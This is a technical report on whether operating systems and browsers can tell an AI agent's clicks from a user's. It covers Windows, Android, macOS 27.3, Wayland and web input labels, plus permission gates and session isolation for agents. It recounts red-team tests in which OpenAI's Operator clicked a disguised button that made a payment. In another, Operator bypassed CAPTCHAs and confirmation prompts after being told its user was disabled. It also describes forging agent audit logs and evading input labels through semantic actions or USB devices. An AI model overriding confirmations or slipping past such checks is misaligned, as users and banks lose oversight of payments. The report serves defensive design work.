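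This system may miss accessibility presses, because they may involve none of the mouse or keyboard events that normally activate a page. If a browser did not count them, a blind customer could press "Choose file" with a screen reader and no file window would open. Chromium's policy of giving accessibility software the same control as a person suggests it should count these presses. Developers should test whether each browser counts them with each screen reader before making a payment depend on activation.

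### Why an unmarked press may come from an agent

All these signals describe input events, but a semantic action such as `Invoke` may not create one. When it doesn't, `GetCurrentInputMessageSource` and `verifyInputEvent` have no input to examine. On a web page, the browser may generate a click in response to the request, but that click's source is the browser.

An application can detect when its "Send" button is activated without a preceding key, mouse or touch event. The press was then probably a semantic action or a call from the application's own code. This is useful to record but does not justify refusing the action, because TalkBack, Android's screen reader, typically activates the selected element this way when a blind person double-taps the screen. A banking app that required a verified touch for every payment would block payments made this way.

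Whether the gap appears also depends on which tool the agent chooses. In a single payment made by one agent using Wang and colleagues' system, the bank might receive a semantic action for the payee, marked keystrokes for the amount, and a semantic action for "Send".

Operating systems also deliberately treat some assistive input as hardware input. Windows does this for programs with UIAccess, as described above. On Android, accessibility features can change touches and keystrokes through a component called the input filter. According to a code comment in another change that the e Foundation reproduces, events from this filter "impersonate real hardware devices". An app that checked only the device number of a touch would get the touchscreen's number, even if the filter had changed the touch.

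This keeps applications from rejecting disabled users' input because of its label, but it also protects input from any other program with the same privileges. Android's separate accessibility flag is a better compromise, since the device number stays compatible with existing apps and the flag lets an app identify accessibility input when it needs to.

An external device, such as the one in *HIDAgent*, defeats the labels more simply. On Windows its input meets the definition of *hardware*, and on Android the dispatcher can sign it like any other key press. A USB device also reports its own manufacturer and model numbers, so a list of approved keyboards would block only devices that report numbers not on the list.

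### Logs that record the user for the agent's actions

Labels also matter after a payment. If a customer disputes the 2,400 euros, the bank will want to know whether the customer or the agent pressed "Send". Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, concluded that current systems usually cannot determine this, a problem they call identity ambiguity. The agent acts with the user's credentials and has none of its own, so the operating system and any downstream service record its actions as the user's.

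In one test, a Microsoft team built a web page with a button labelled "Enter the blog" and lined it up exactly with a hidden form belonging to another site. They then asked OpenAI's Operator to enter the blog and summarise the latest post. Operator clicked the only visible button. Because the browser was logged in to the other site, the click submitted a simulated payment there, and nothing in that site's logs distinguished it from a customer's own click.

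A label showing that an agent had clicked would have given the payment site a reason to ask for confirmation, and would later have helped an investigator work out where to look. It would not have exposed the deception, because the same trick works on people. Jones and colleagues want every agent action to carry a cryptographic tag for this purpose. An honest agent could supply one, but `Invoke` takes no arguments, so on Windows the tag would have to reach the application some other way.

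An application also cannot assume that the agent consulted its user. In another test, the team told the agent that its user had a motor impairment, and the agent went past CAPTCHAs and confirmation prompts on its own. It treated the disability as a reason to override its instructions. These clicks would look the same in the log as clicks the user had approved.

The main case studies are all from 2025 and cover only Operator or its model, and OpenAI has since made changes in response. Jones and colleagues report that the same kinds of attack worked on several other agents, but they keep the details confidential and give no success rates. The attribution finding depends less on those experiments than the rest of the paper does, because it follows from what the agent sends and what the receiving service can see.

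A more recent survey of 274 papers by Shahriar and colleagues repeats the diagnosis. They write that agents inherit the user's session without cryptographic attribution, so logs cannot show whether the agent or the user took an action. They take this claim from Jones and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence for it.

The wording is also somewhat too strong for software on the customer's own device. A Windows application can log whether input came from hardware or ordinary `SendInput`, and an Android app may be able to log the accessibility flag. The claim fits websites best, because the bank's web server receives requests from a logged-in browser without the operating system's labels, and the bank's page can report at most that the click was trusted.

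Jones and colleagues mostly use "input provenance" for the source of the content that an agent reads, such as whether an instruction came from the user or from a comment on a web page. In this report, it means the source of the action that an application receives. Both sources can be misidentified in the same incident. A hidden instruction on a page may lead the agent to pay the wrong person, after which the bank records the payment as the customer's own.

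The agent's own records are not enough to establish where an input came from. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examines agents as if they were operating systems and notes that an agent has no identity of its own that the system could attach permissions to. The agent also writes its own audit log, in files that its tools can change. When the researchers forged an entry in the right format, all three command-line agents tested loaded it on restart as a message from the user.

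*Mind the Web* (2025) proposes that agents send websites their identifier and type, as browsers send their name and version in a User-Agent header. A bank could then apply a spending limit to declared agents and record which one made each payment. Like the browser header, the declaration depends on the sender's honesty, so it would help with agents that the customer installed and the bank permits, but not with malware.

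### Where the assumption still holds

Software can still rely on narrower versions of the assumption that input comes from the user. On Android, an ordinary app without accessibility access cannot inject touches into another app's window. This rules out a large class of malware as the source of a verified touch that lacks the accessibility flag, though the touch could still come from system software, developer tools or an external device. On Windows, an application running at a higher integrity level than ordinary programs does not receive clicks they forge, but it can receive forged clicks from programs that have UIAccess or run at the same integrity level. In the browser, `isTrusted` remains a sound defence against input forged by scripts on the page.

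The assumption also holds reasonably well on a machine whose owner controls both the software and the ports. If a bank's own terminal has no exposed USB socket and runs only the assistive programs the bank installed, its input comes from whoever is standing at it. The bank can't assume the same about a customer's laptop, because it doesn't control the laptop's software or ports.

On an ordinary device, an *injected* or accessibility label is good evidence that software took part, and the bank can then ask for approval of the payment. The absence of a label shows only that the input did not come by the route that the label covers. In the table, "What it excludes" lists the sources an application can rule out when a signal shows nothing suspicious. None of the signals rules out an external device that acts as a keyboard or mouse.

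| Signal | Who sets it | Who can read it | What it excludes | What else it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows injected-event flags | Windows | A program with a low-level hook | Input sent through `SendInput` | Semantic actions; messages sent straight to a window |
| Windows message origin | Windows | The application handling the message | `SendInput` from programs without UIAccess | Programs with UIAccess; semantic actions |
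| macOS event source fields | The posting program and macOS | The receiving application and event taps | Cooperating programs that identify themselves | Programs that disguise their events; semantic actions |
| X11 `send_event` | The display server | The receiving application | Events sent directly to a window | XTEST input; AT-SPI actions |
| Android verified event | The input dispatcher | The app that received the event | Events that an app invented or altered | Semantic actions; which program injected the event |
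| Android accessibility flag | The input dispatcher | Apps with access to the flag | Gestures that an accessibility service made or changed | Semantic actions; which service was involved |
| `isTrusted` | The browser | Scripts on the page | Clicks made by the page's scripts | DevTools input; synthetic input; accessibility presses |
| User activation | The browser | Scripts on the page | Scripts acting with no recent input | The same routes as `isTrusted`; which action the input was meant for |

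## Deciding which programs may use accessibility control

The bank receives the labels on an input event only after an agent has acted. An operating system can check earlier, when a program first asks for permission to read and operate other programs. Most systems check little after granting that permission, so what they verify beforehand matters a great deal.

Windows checks who signed a program and where it is installed. Google reviews what an Android developer says an app is for. Apple has mostly left the decision to the Mac's user and is now adding its own review for assistive technology. Only Google's store rules address whether a person or a model chooses the program's actions.

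### Windows checks the file

UIAccess, the Windows flag for assistive technology, lets a program control the windows of more privileged programs. A program requests it in its manifest, which is data that describes the program to Windows. Windows checks that the program's file has a valid signature from a certificate the computer trusts, and that it is in a protected folder such as Program Files. The signature identifies the publisher and shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. Putting a file in a protected folder requires administrator rights.

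Neither check depends on the program's purpose. A company that sells agents can get a signing certificate just as a maker of screen readers can, and its installer can put the program in Program Files. Windows will then treat the agent like a screen reader, including by labeling its keystrokes as hardware input.

An agent rarely needs UIAccess. Any ordinary program can use UI Automation and `SendInput` on other programs at its own integrity level, and a bank's desktop application normally runs at that level. Refusing an agent UIAccess therefore stops it from controlling programs running as administrator, but it can still fill in the bank's payment form.

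### Android checks the declared purpose

On Android, the user turns on each accessibility service in the system settings. A developer can also declare a service an accessibility tool by setting the `isAccessibilityTool` attribute in its metadata file. According to Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, an app qualifies only if its primary purpose is to support people with disabilities. Screen readers, switch systems, voice input and braille systems qualify, and tools for people with cognitive impairments can qualify. Google excludes assistants, automation tools, password managers and antivirus programs.

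Google reviews the claim for apps in its Play store. The developer names a core feature that needs the accessibility interface, selects the kinds of disability the app serves, describes its users, and links to a short video of someone turning on and using the service. This is reasonable evidence of the app's purpose, but weaker evidence of its behaviour when a model chooses its actions, because one video can show only a few of the things the model might do.

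Developers have good reasons to want the label. Declared tools are exempt from the requirement that other apps show a separate disclosure and get the user's consent before using the interface. They are also the only apps in the store that may use the interface to act autonomously.

Google's *Preview* of its policy changes says that, from 28 January 2026, an app may not use Android's accessibility interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions". Google described this as a clarification of existing rules. It argued that such an app can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge or consent.

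Google's guidance still allows "deterministic, rule-based automation", in which the app follows steps that a person has defined in advance. For example, an app may open a navigation program whenever the phone connects to a car, because a person chose both the trigger and the action.

Google's guidance does not directly discuss agents that work on request. A developer might argue that the rule does not cover them because it joins its three verbs with "and". If a customer tells an agent to pay a plumber's invoice, for example, the customer initiated the payment, and the agent only planned and executed it. I think this argument is weak, because Google limits its exception to static scripts, and an agent that works out its own steps is not following one.

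The policy's wording creates a smaller difficulty for developers of autonomous tools for disabled people. Under the policy text in the preview, developers cannot request the interface for an autonomous app, and no exemption is listed there. The exemption for verified accessibility tools is in a separate guidance page that the policy refers to, and it applies only when the autonomous function serves the app's core purpose of assisting disabled people. A developer who plans to rely on the exemption should get the app's declaration approved before building much that depends on it.

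The rule is a condition of distribution through Google Play. Google can suspend an app or terminate a developer's account for breaking it, but the rule doesn't change what an accessibility service can do. Someone who installs an agent from another source gets a program that Google Play has not reviewed. The rule also doesn't cover an agent that operates the phone from outside as a USB keyboard. It should reduce the number of honest agents that reach the bank's app through an accessibility service, but the bank can't use it to determine what caused a particular press.

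#### Advanced Protection Mode

A technical block would be stronger than a store rule, and Google has tested one. Advanced Protection Mode, introduced with Android 16, turns on Android's strongest security features with a single switch for people at high risk of attack. Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* describes a restriction in Android Canary 2602, an early test version from February 2026. With the mode on, users could enable only accessibility services classed as accessibility tools, and Android revoked the permission from other services that already had it.

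In the test, an app called dynamicSpot, which imitates an iPhone notification feature, was greyed out with a message that Advanced Protection had restricted it. Screen readers and other apps classified as accessibility tools were unaffected. Google had not announced the change, and Android Authority thought it might arrive with the stable release of Android 17. Because the test does not show that the feature has shipped, a bank should test the current Android release before assuming that its high-risk customers have this protection.

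Even where the block works, it depends on apps being classified correctly, and developers classify their own apps by setting the attribute in the app's metadata. Google Play can reject a false declaration, but an app from elsewhere may make the same declaration without any review. The block therefore needs a separate control on where apps come from.

### Apple changes who gives consent

The macOS Accessibility setting, which lets apps control other programs, has long covered more than assistive technology. Before macOS 27, Apple described it as allowing apps to run scripts and system commands to control the Mac. Switch-control programs used it, but so did window managers, automation tools, security software and, later, agents.

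#### The end of silent grants in macOS 27

On a Mac owned by an employer, administrators could use a configuration profile to grant Accessibility to a named program without a prompt. Apple deprecated this use of profiles in macOS 26.2 and announced in *WWDC26 app management updates*, written before macOS 27 came out, that the new version would remove it.

In the replacement, the administrator sets default permissions for an app, and the Mac shows the employee one prompt to accept them all when the app first starts. The prompt includes the organisation's name, the app's name and a reason the organisation supplies. "Allow" is the default button. If the employee chooses "Not Now", the usual separate prompts appear instead.

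This gives the employee a choice, but clicking a preselected button under the employer's name is weak evidence that the employee understood the permission. It also causes problems for programs that cannot show a prompt. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, one company explained that its monitoring program runs in the background with no windows, so the employee has no opportunity to agree. The company needed the permission only to read the title of the front window, but the old system had given it control of the whole Mac.

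Developers' tests suggest that the removal was less complete than Apple's documentation implied. In the fifth beta of macOS 27, one team found that the system accepted an old profile but ignored its Accessibility entry. Another team applied its old profile to a freshly erased Mac, where it still granted access, although the user could now switch that access off. When the user switched access back on, the program's permission check passed but its requests to other programs failed.

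Apple renamed the setting "Device Control and Data Access" in the sixth beta. A third developer, who saw the new name, reported that the profile worked and that switching access off and on again restored it. An Apple engineer in the discussion confirmed that the company was still fixing bugs in this area and said of the off switch, "We really want the user to be in control here."

In a second forum discussion, *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, the same engineer quoted documentation stating that macOS 27.0 removes the ability to grant access by profile. Administrators complained about the disruption. One had tried the replacement, and the support team at Jamf, which makes device-management software, then said that Apple's new configuration type was not valid on any version of macOS.

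All these reports concern test versions. On a released version, an administrator should check whether an old profile still grants access, whether the user can withdraw that access, and whether the program then loses control. The displayed setting is not sufficient evidence, because in at least one beta it did not match what the program could do.

#### The split in macOS 27.3

Apple's next change, announced on 2 October 2026 in direct response to agents, was to tighten controls on Full Disk Access, a separate permission that gives a program access to a user's files, mail, messages and browsing history. Lung (2026), in *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps*, reported Apple's warning that the risks would grow as agents became more capable and autonomous. By then, more than 35 million people were using OpenAI's agent tools, up from 10 million in July. The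 announcement came days after a dispute over whether Meta's Muse agent had read private messages without clear permission.

On 16 November, Apple released the second developer beta of macOS 27.3, which extended the new controls to programs that operate other programs. In macOS 27.2, a single setting, "Device Control and Data Access", let a program send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any app. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes Chance Miller of the news site 9to5Mac on how Apple divided this setting. "Accessibility" is now for assistive technologies, while "System & App Protection Override" is for programs that control other apps or automate tasks, so a general agent belongs under the latter.

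Under the override setting, the user can choose which apps a program may control. For example, the user could let an agent operate Mail but not Messages, or let a bookkeeping agent operate the accounting program but not the banking app.

The user can also choose not to limit a program's access. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, quotes Apple's support document, according to which a program allowed to bypass system protections can "fully control your Mac and apps". Such a program can also see background windows and capture every keystroke. According to the document, the narrower choice is available when "some apps" ask for the permission, so an administrator cannot assume that it will appear for every agent.

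Limiting an agent to certain apps also doesn't restrict what it does within them. If the customer lets the agent control the browser, the list of allowed apps can't permit a search page while blocking the customer's bank website. A terminal, the program for typing commands to the computer, is also a poor choice for the list because its commands can affect much more than its own window.

Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* reports that users "can require apps to ask each time they need access", and IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* describes the same option. Neither article specifies how long each approval lasts. If it lasts a whole session, the customer might agree when the agent opens the invoice and see no further prompt when it presses "Send".

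The beta also shows a menu bar indicator when one program controls another through the override setting. Some early testers complained that they could not dismiss it, even for window managers they had already approved. Their complaint was reasonable, because an indicator that stays on all day for a harmless program will do little to alert users to an agent.

Makers of assistive technology can ask Apple for an entitlement, a right that Apple approves for a particular app. It lets new installations of the app behave as they did before macOS 27.3. Help Net Security reports that apps Apple already knows keep that behaviour for now without an entitlement, and that Apple promised further details. Until Apple publishes its criteria, developers cannot tell whether an agent built for disabled people would qualify.

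The new rules apply to new requests, so permissions that users granted earlier remain valid. If a user gave an agent full control under macOS 27.2, the agent keeps that control after the upgrade unless the user changes it in the settings.

AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) reported that Apple had released a third public beta on 1 December 2026 and that the final version was due later that month. According to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*, the third beta removed hidden settings that had let users turn off some of the new privacy features. It also made permissions easier to grant by listing the apps that had recently asked for them.

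Some developers think Apple should have added narrower permissions instead of more warnings. *macOS 27.3*, an article on the German technology site ifun.de, reports proposals for permissions that only allow reading, expire after a set time or exclude certain folders. These proposals mostly concern files, but they would also suit accessibility control. For example, an agent that only summarises a window could have read-only access, and an agent that processes invoices for one afternoon could have access that expires that day.

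Viticci has some sympathy for the argument that the warnings favour Apple's own assistant, Siri, which has comparable access to the user's data but does not go through the same permission process. He still prefers the new system to the old one, because cautious users can restrict an agent and experienced users can still give it full access. For the bank, this means that the list of programs with override permission may not include every agent on the Mac.

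### What each gate lets through

| Gate | What it verifies | Who decides | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows UIAccess | A trusted signature and a protected folder | Whoever installs the program as administrator | Any signed agent; agents that do not need UIAccess |
| Android's accessibility setting | That the service has been turned on | The user | Malware that persuades the user to turn it on |
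| Google Play's review | The purpose the developer declares | Google | Apps from other sources; false declarations that Google misses |
| Advanced Protection Mode, as tested in February 2026 | That the service is classed as an accessibility tool | The user who turns on the mode | Services with a false classification |
| "Accessibility" in macOS 27.3 beta | That the program is assistive technology, through an entitlement | Apple and the user | Programs with older permissions |
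| "System & App Protection Override" in macOS 27.3 beta | That the user chose certain apps, or full control | The user | Mistakes and hostile instructions inside an allowed app |

The first permission a program receives matters most, because a program that can generate clicks may be able to approve its own later requests.

### Can an agent be assistive technology?

Google and Apple both distinguish assistive technology from all other programs. A general agent falls in the second group even when the person using it is disabled. Google comes close to stating this in its guidance, which gives the example of a voice-activated assistant for a large population that does not qualify as an accessibility tool, even though it sometimes helps people with motor impairments.

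A woman who can press only one button reliably might pay her invoices with switch control. Scanning every element once on a 468-element screen, like the one in the Zoom task, would take almost eight minutes at one second each. Real switch systems are much faster because they scan in groups, but filling in a long form is still hard work. With an agent, she could ask for the payment in one sentence.

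The agent lets her use the device, as assistive technology is supposed to do, even though most of its other users could have managed without it. If a platform bars the agent because it is too widely useful, she must wait for somebody to build a special version, which may cost more or improve more slowly because its market is small. A program that does not count as assistive technology also has a weaker claim to access under the Section 508 rules.

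The case against counting agents as assistive technology starts from Microsoft's reason for trusting such technology, which is that it acts on the user's input. When the woman selects "Send" with her switch, the program relays her decision. An agent decides which button to press and can be misled by text on the screen. If helping some disabled users were enough to qualify, nearly every general agent would qualify, and platforms could no longer give screen readers special trust without giving it to those agents too.

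An agent can also skip approval because of a claim of disability, as Operator did in the test by Jones and colleagues. The danger may be greater for a blind person who relies on an agent both to act and to describe the result, because a mistake in the description could hide a mistake in the action.

I think the disagreement is easier to settle if we separate permission to operate the interface from permission for a program's button press to count as the user's own decision. The word "accessibility" has bundled the two together. A switch-control program needs both. The woman's agent needs the first, and she would lose a great deal if a platform refused it. The agent does not need the second for a payment, provided she can approve the payment in a way that works for her.

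Apple's split comes closer to this than Google's store rule does. On macOS 27.3, she could give the agent override permission for the apps she chooses and keep her switch-control program under "Accessibility" so that she can use it to answer prompts. On Android, the store rule leaves her without a general agent that works through the accessibility interface, although a tool built mainly for disabled people may act autonomously. Apple's approach still takes more effort for her than for most people, since every additional prompt means more scanning and more presses.

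Both companies examine the program and do not ask users to prove that they are disabled. They are right not to ask, because such proof would expose medical information without showing whether the agent was safe. But this approach also means that they treat an agent the same way whether its user finds it convenient or cannot manage without it.

### A procedure for granting, narrowing and revoking access

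The person deciding may be a device's owner, a relative who helps with it, or an administrator responsible for thousands of devices. The following order works for all three.

1. Find out whether the program needs accessibility control at all. Google requires developers to use narrower interfaces where they can, and the same principle is useful everywhere. A program that only reads calendar entries can ask for the calendar. On Windows, refuse UIAccess unless the task involves windows that an ordinary program cannot operate.

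2. Establish which program is asking. Check the publisher's signature and install the program from the publisher or a store that reviews it. Treat an `isAccessibilityTool` declaration as a claim by the developer unless a store has reviewed it.

3. Ask who chooses each action. If a person does, as with a screen reader or switch control, grant full access and keep repeated prompts out of the way, because the user may need the program to answer them. If a fixed script does, allow only the apps named in the script. If a model does, start with the apps needed for the current task and leave out banking apps, password managers, terminals and the system settings.

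4. Ask whether the user depends on the program because of a disability. If so, widen the access until the person can do everything they need to do, including banking. Keep a separate approval for payments and other sensitive actions, in a form the person can use without the agent.

5. On a Mac with the new controls, turn on asking each time for an agent that works only occasionally. For an agent in constant use, a short list of allowed apps is probably better, because people who see the same prompt all day tend to stop reading it.

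6. Review the permissions after every major system upgrade and whenever a program gains a new function. On macOS 27.3, look specifically for old permissions with full control, remove them and grant them again with limits. An automation tool that ran fixed scripts last year may have become an agent through an update, and it then belongs under a different answer to step 3.

7. Before revoking access from a program that someone depends on, make sure that another input method works. Otherwise the person may be unable to use the device, or even to restore the permission.

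8. After revoking access, confirm that the program has lost it by asking it to do something harmless, such as pressing a button in a calculator. If you suspect that the program is malicious, disconnect the device and remove the program instead of testing it. In either case, end its other access as well. An agent that can no longer use the accessibility interface may still have a connection to the browser or a logged-in session at the bank.

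## Separating, labelling and refusing agent input in the operating system

Once an agent has permission to control other programs, the operating system can still keep its actions apart from the user's. It can run the agent in a separate account, session or display, label each action with a reliable record of its source, or make the system's most sensitive prompts ignore input from programs. Microsoft and Google have started to offer separation for agents. Labelling exists only in partial forms. Protected prompts are much older than agents and were designed mainly to guard against malware.

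### An account and session for the agent

A Windows session contains everything belonging to one login, including the running programs, the desktop and the clipboard. An agent that works in the user's session shares all of it, so Windows records the agent's work as the user's. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced an alternative called the agent workspace, which gives an agent its own desktop and a standard account without administrator rights.

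In the invoice example, Windows would start a second session under the agent's account. The agent would open the bank's application there and fill in the form while the customer kept working in the first session. Every click in the second session would come from the agent, whether it used `Invoke`, `SendInput` or a browser command. Separation therefore avoids the main weakness of event labels, which is that they miss some input routes. It also protects the customer's windows. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), isolating the agent's session mitigates forged input, false windows and data leaks between sessions.

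Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the workspace as a preview that is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and the setting applies to everyone who uses the computer. The agent can then run any program installed for all users. It can also ask to read and change files in six of the user's folders, such as Documents and Downloads. In later preview builds, the user can choose whether each agent has this access always, never or only after asking.

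Microsoft has since built session isolation into Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a layer of Windows that enforces a developer's rules about what an agent may reach. MXC became generally available in October 2026, according to Microsoft's *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), reproduced on the Windows 11 Forum. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that each session container has its own account, desktop and clipboard, and lets agents work with applications. In June, however, Microsoft had said the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, which normally have no desktop that a person can see or use. Anyone planning to run a computer-use agent in an MXC session should first test whether it can operate an ordinary window in the installed version.

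It also matters whether Microsoft treats the separation as a security boundary, because it will then fix any way through as a vulnerability. In 2025 Microsoft promised that the agent workspace rested on security boundaries, but the June 2026 preview of MXC came with a warning not to treat its profiles as security boundaries yet. Administrators should look for an explicit commitment that covers the release and container type they use.

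#### What separation costs

The customer's saved logins stay in the customer's session, so the agent has to log in to the bank again. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues advise agents to use the browser that is already running. The second login gives the bank's server valid credentials from the customer's computer but no information about the Windows account behind them. Windows can use the agent's separate identity, but it doesn't automatically send that identity to the bank.

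Windows can give the agent's session an identity from Entra, Microsoft's service for managing accounts, that an organisation's other systems can recognise. Windows 365 for Agents runs the agent on a separate computer in Microsoft's cloud and gives each agent a dedicated Entra account tied to its session. As of October 2026, Microsoft still described Entra's ability to tell agent activity from human activity as a coming feature for agents on the user's own machine.

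Separation can also make an agent harder for a disabled user to supervise. A screen reader in the user's session may be unable to read windows in the agent's session, because the separation is designed to block that kind of access. If the agent's progress appears only as video of another desktop, a blind customer can't spot the 2,400 euros that a sighted customer could see. The program that displays the agent's work needs to provide an accessibility tree for it.

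#### When separation fails

Some failures are easy to see. When shutting down, early users of the workspace could get a warning that someone else was still using the PC, because Windows treated the agent as another user. An agent that lacks a file or a login will usually stop and report the problem.

An agent that runs in the wrong session is hard to notice because it works normally. An agent can reach files and applications through small servers called connectors. Under Microsoft's preview rules, Windows runs a connector in the agent's session if its developer has packaged it in the required way. An unpackaged connector runs in the user's session, with the user's access, so parts of one agent could act under two different accounts. A tester can check for this by looking up which account owns each of the agent's processes while the agent carries out a test task.

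Shared files can also carry an error across the boundary. Suppose an agent with write access to the Documents folder changes the account number in a saved invoice, and the customer then opens the invoice and pays it personally. The records correctly attribute the payment to the customer, and only the file's history would lead an investigator to the agent. Windows also grants folder permission to the application that hosts the connectors, so if the user allows access for one connector, every other connector in that application gets it.

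### A separate display on Android

Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a framework that separates an agent's input from the user's while the agent works in the user's account. Only assistants preinstalled by the phone's manufacturer can use it, because it requires a privileged permission. The assistant requests a session covering up to six apps, and Android shows a dialog asking the user to allow it. Android then runs the apps, one after another, on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant takes screenshots and simulates taps, swipes and typing. Android allows only one session at a time.

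The framework lets these assistants work without the accessibility interface, which Google Play's rules bar general agents from using. It offers no such alternative to independent developers, so the woman who pays her invoices with one switch could use the assistant that came with her phone, but not a rival that suited her needs better.

Because the apps keep their existing data, the bank's app would already be logged in. This avoids the second login that Windows requires, but the assistant's actions again appear to the bank's server to come from its customer. Google tells developers that their apps will work with the framework unchanged, and its guide describes no way for an app to detect when an assistant is operating it. A developer could check the display number in Android's verified touch events, which should differ between the virtual display and the phone's screen. But people also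 use apps on other displays, such as when casting to a larger screen, so an unfamiliar number would justify asking the user about the input but not refusing it.

The assistant can hand control back to the user, and Google suggests doing so to confirm a transaction. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, users of its Gemini assistant can also tap "View progress" to see the virtual phone and then "Take control". A customer who looked before the payment went through could catch the wrong amount. But when nobody is looking, the handover depends on the assistant, which may not stop if it has misread 2,400 euros as 240.

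Users can choose whether Gemini must ask before it automates an app. In a test version of Android 16, 9to5Google found this setting only on the Pixel 10. Google's own app was the only one listed, and the default was "Ask every time". "Always allow" removes the prompt, which was the only point at which users were certain to learn that automation had begun.

Android Authority found an option in unreleased code that keeps the virtual display unlocked after the phone locks, if the user had unlocked the phone before the session began. If Google ships that option, a banking app could run normally while the phone is locked and unattended, so apps could not rely on an unlocked display as a sign that the owner is nearby.

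### What a label would have to contain

Separation is of little use when a person wants to work alongside the agent in the same window, so the operating system then has to mark individual actions. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes controls for agents that run in the user's session. Windows can tag an agent's processes, and the tokens that carry its identity, so that an administrator can attribute its activity later. This should help a company find out which program changed a file, but it does not let the bank's application determine who has just pressed "Send".

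For that, the operating system would need to deliver something like the following with each action. No current system provides all of it.

```
action         press
element        "Send", in the bank's payment window
requested by   InvoiceHelper 3.2, publisher verified
permission     control of other programs
on behalf of   the customer's account on this computer
route          accessibility interface
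number, time   58213, 10:04:17
signature      made by the operating system
```

The label has to identify the particular program separately from the person it acted for. Microsoft already does this in the tokens that agents use to reach online services, where one field identifies the agent and another identifies the account whose access it is using. A service can read both fields, so it can log the agent as well as the customer. These tokens cover requests to services, not button presses in a window, but the same separation would also suit input labels.

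The "permission" line records which kind of access the program received. An operating system can't detect whether a model or a person chose an action, so it must rely on information recorded when it granted control. Apple's new distinction between assistive technology and other controlling programs would supply this information on a Mac. On Android, Google's review of accessibility tools could supply it for apps from Google's store.

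The number and time prevent a program from copying the label from a genuine press by the customer and attaching it to a later press of its own. For an action that enters text, the label must also cover the text. Otherwise, another program could change 240 to 2,400 and the label would still attribute the entry to an honest source.

The operating system should sign the label, not the agent, because a malicious program would label its own input as coming from a keyboard. For an app on the same device, a secret key held by the system is enough, as in Android's event verification, because the app can have the system check the signature. The bank's server cannot use the device's system this way, so it needs a public-key signature, which anyone can check without being able to produce one, and evidence that the key belongs to a genuine operating system.

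#### Semantic actions need labels too

A system that labelled only mouse and keyboard events would miss most presses by an agent that favours the accessibility interface, as GPT-5.4 did in tests by Wang and colleagues. It would also give agents a reason to prefer the unlabelled route.

The operating system is well placed to close this gap. On Windows, UI Automation already relays `Invoke` from the agent to the application. Microsoft could leave `Invoke` unchanged and add a function that an application calls while handling the request to find out where it came from, much as `GetCurrentInputMessageSource` does for input messages. Existing applications would still run, and a bank's application could call the new function to check the source of a request.

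On Linux, AT-SPI requests travel over D-Bus, a message system that gives each sender an address and can report the process behind it. But the standard interface toolkits receive these requests before the application's own code runs, and turn them into ordinary button presses without passing the sender along. Toolkit developers would have to preserve that information for applications to use it.

#### Costs and failures of labelling

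A detailed label can expose a disability. If every program could see that a press came from a screen reader, a shop or an employer could learn that the user is blind without asking. The operating system could reduce this risk by telling ordinary applications which program made a press only if that program holds the general permission to control others. A screen reader's press would then look the same as a press of a physical key, while an agent's press would carry the agent's name. A user who depends on an agent because of a disability would still be marked as using one, so a bank must not treat that mark as grounds for refusal.

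A label can also be accurate but name the wrong program. If the agent types a command into a terminal, the terminal starts a script, and the script presses "Send", a label that records only the last step names the script instead of the agent. To prevent this, the operating system has to pass the agent's label from each program to the ones it starts and, where possible, along with requests between programs. An administrator can recognise this failure when the log lists many actions by terminals, browsers and script interpreters but none by the agent that was known to be running.

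### Linux's separate channel for emulated input

Under Wayland, remote-support tools and agents can use the remote-desktop portal, a service between programs and the desktop, to request permission to control other windows. The program requests a session for keyboard, pointer or touchscreen input. The desktop shows a dialog, and if the user agrees, the program may send input until the session ends.

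After the portal handles permission, libei, a library for emulated input, can carry the events over a separate connection. The compositor offers the program emulated devices, and the program sends its keystrokes and pointer movements through them. Since no physical keyboard input arrives on that connection, the compositor can identify which events are emulated and which connection they came from. It can pause one agent's devices, or ignore them while a password prompt is open, without affecting the user's keyboard.

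This is better provenance than X11 had, but only the compositor has it, because the Wayland event that reaches the bank's application doesn't include the source. The compositor can therefore refuse an agent's input on the bank's behalf, but the bank can't make that decision itself.

Agents can bypass libei in two other ways. They can perform semantic actions through AT-SPI or, with enough privileges, create a virtual keyboard in the Linux kernel, which the compositor will ordinarily treat like a physical one. Program names are also only partly reliable. The portal can identify an app that runs in a sandbox such as Flatpak, but for an ordinary program it often has to rely on information the program could influence.

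The portal burdens users mainly through its dialog. An agent that starts ten tasks a day would trigger it ten times, so the portal lets the user save the permission, and the program can then reopen the session without asking. This is essential for people who rely on an alternative input program, because the dialog may appear before the program they need to answer it is running. A saved permission also lets an agent start later sessions with nobody at the desk.

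### Prompts that accept no input from programs

Labels let a receiver decide what to do with an agent's action. For a few decisions, such as granting administrator rights, the operating system can refuse the action outright.

On Windows, integrity levels keep ordinary programs from answering such a prompt, and the secure desktop is meant to keep out UIAccess programs as well. When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows by default switches from the user's desktop to a separate desktop that only trusted system processes can use, and shows the consent prompt there over a dimmed picture of the user's windows. The agent is still running on the user's desktop, so its clicks go there and it can't draw a false message over the prompt.

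An administrator can turn off the secure desktop. Another policy lets UIAccess programs request prompts on the ordinary desktop, so that someone giving remote help can see and answer them. Either setting lets privileged agents interact with the prompts, which the secure desktop was meant to prevent.

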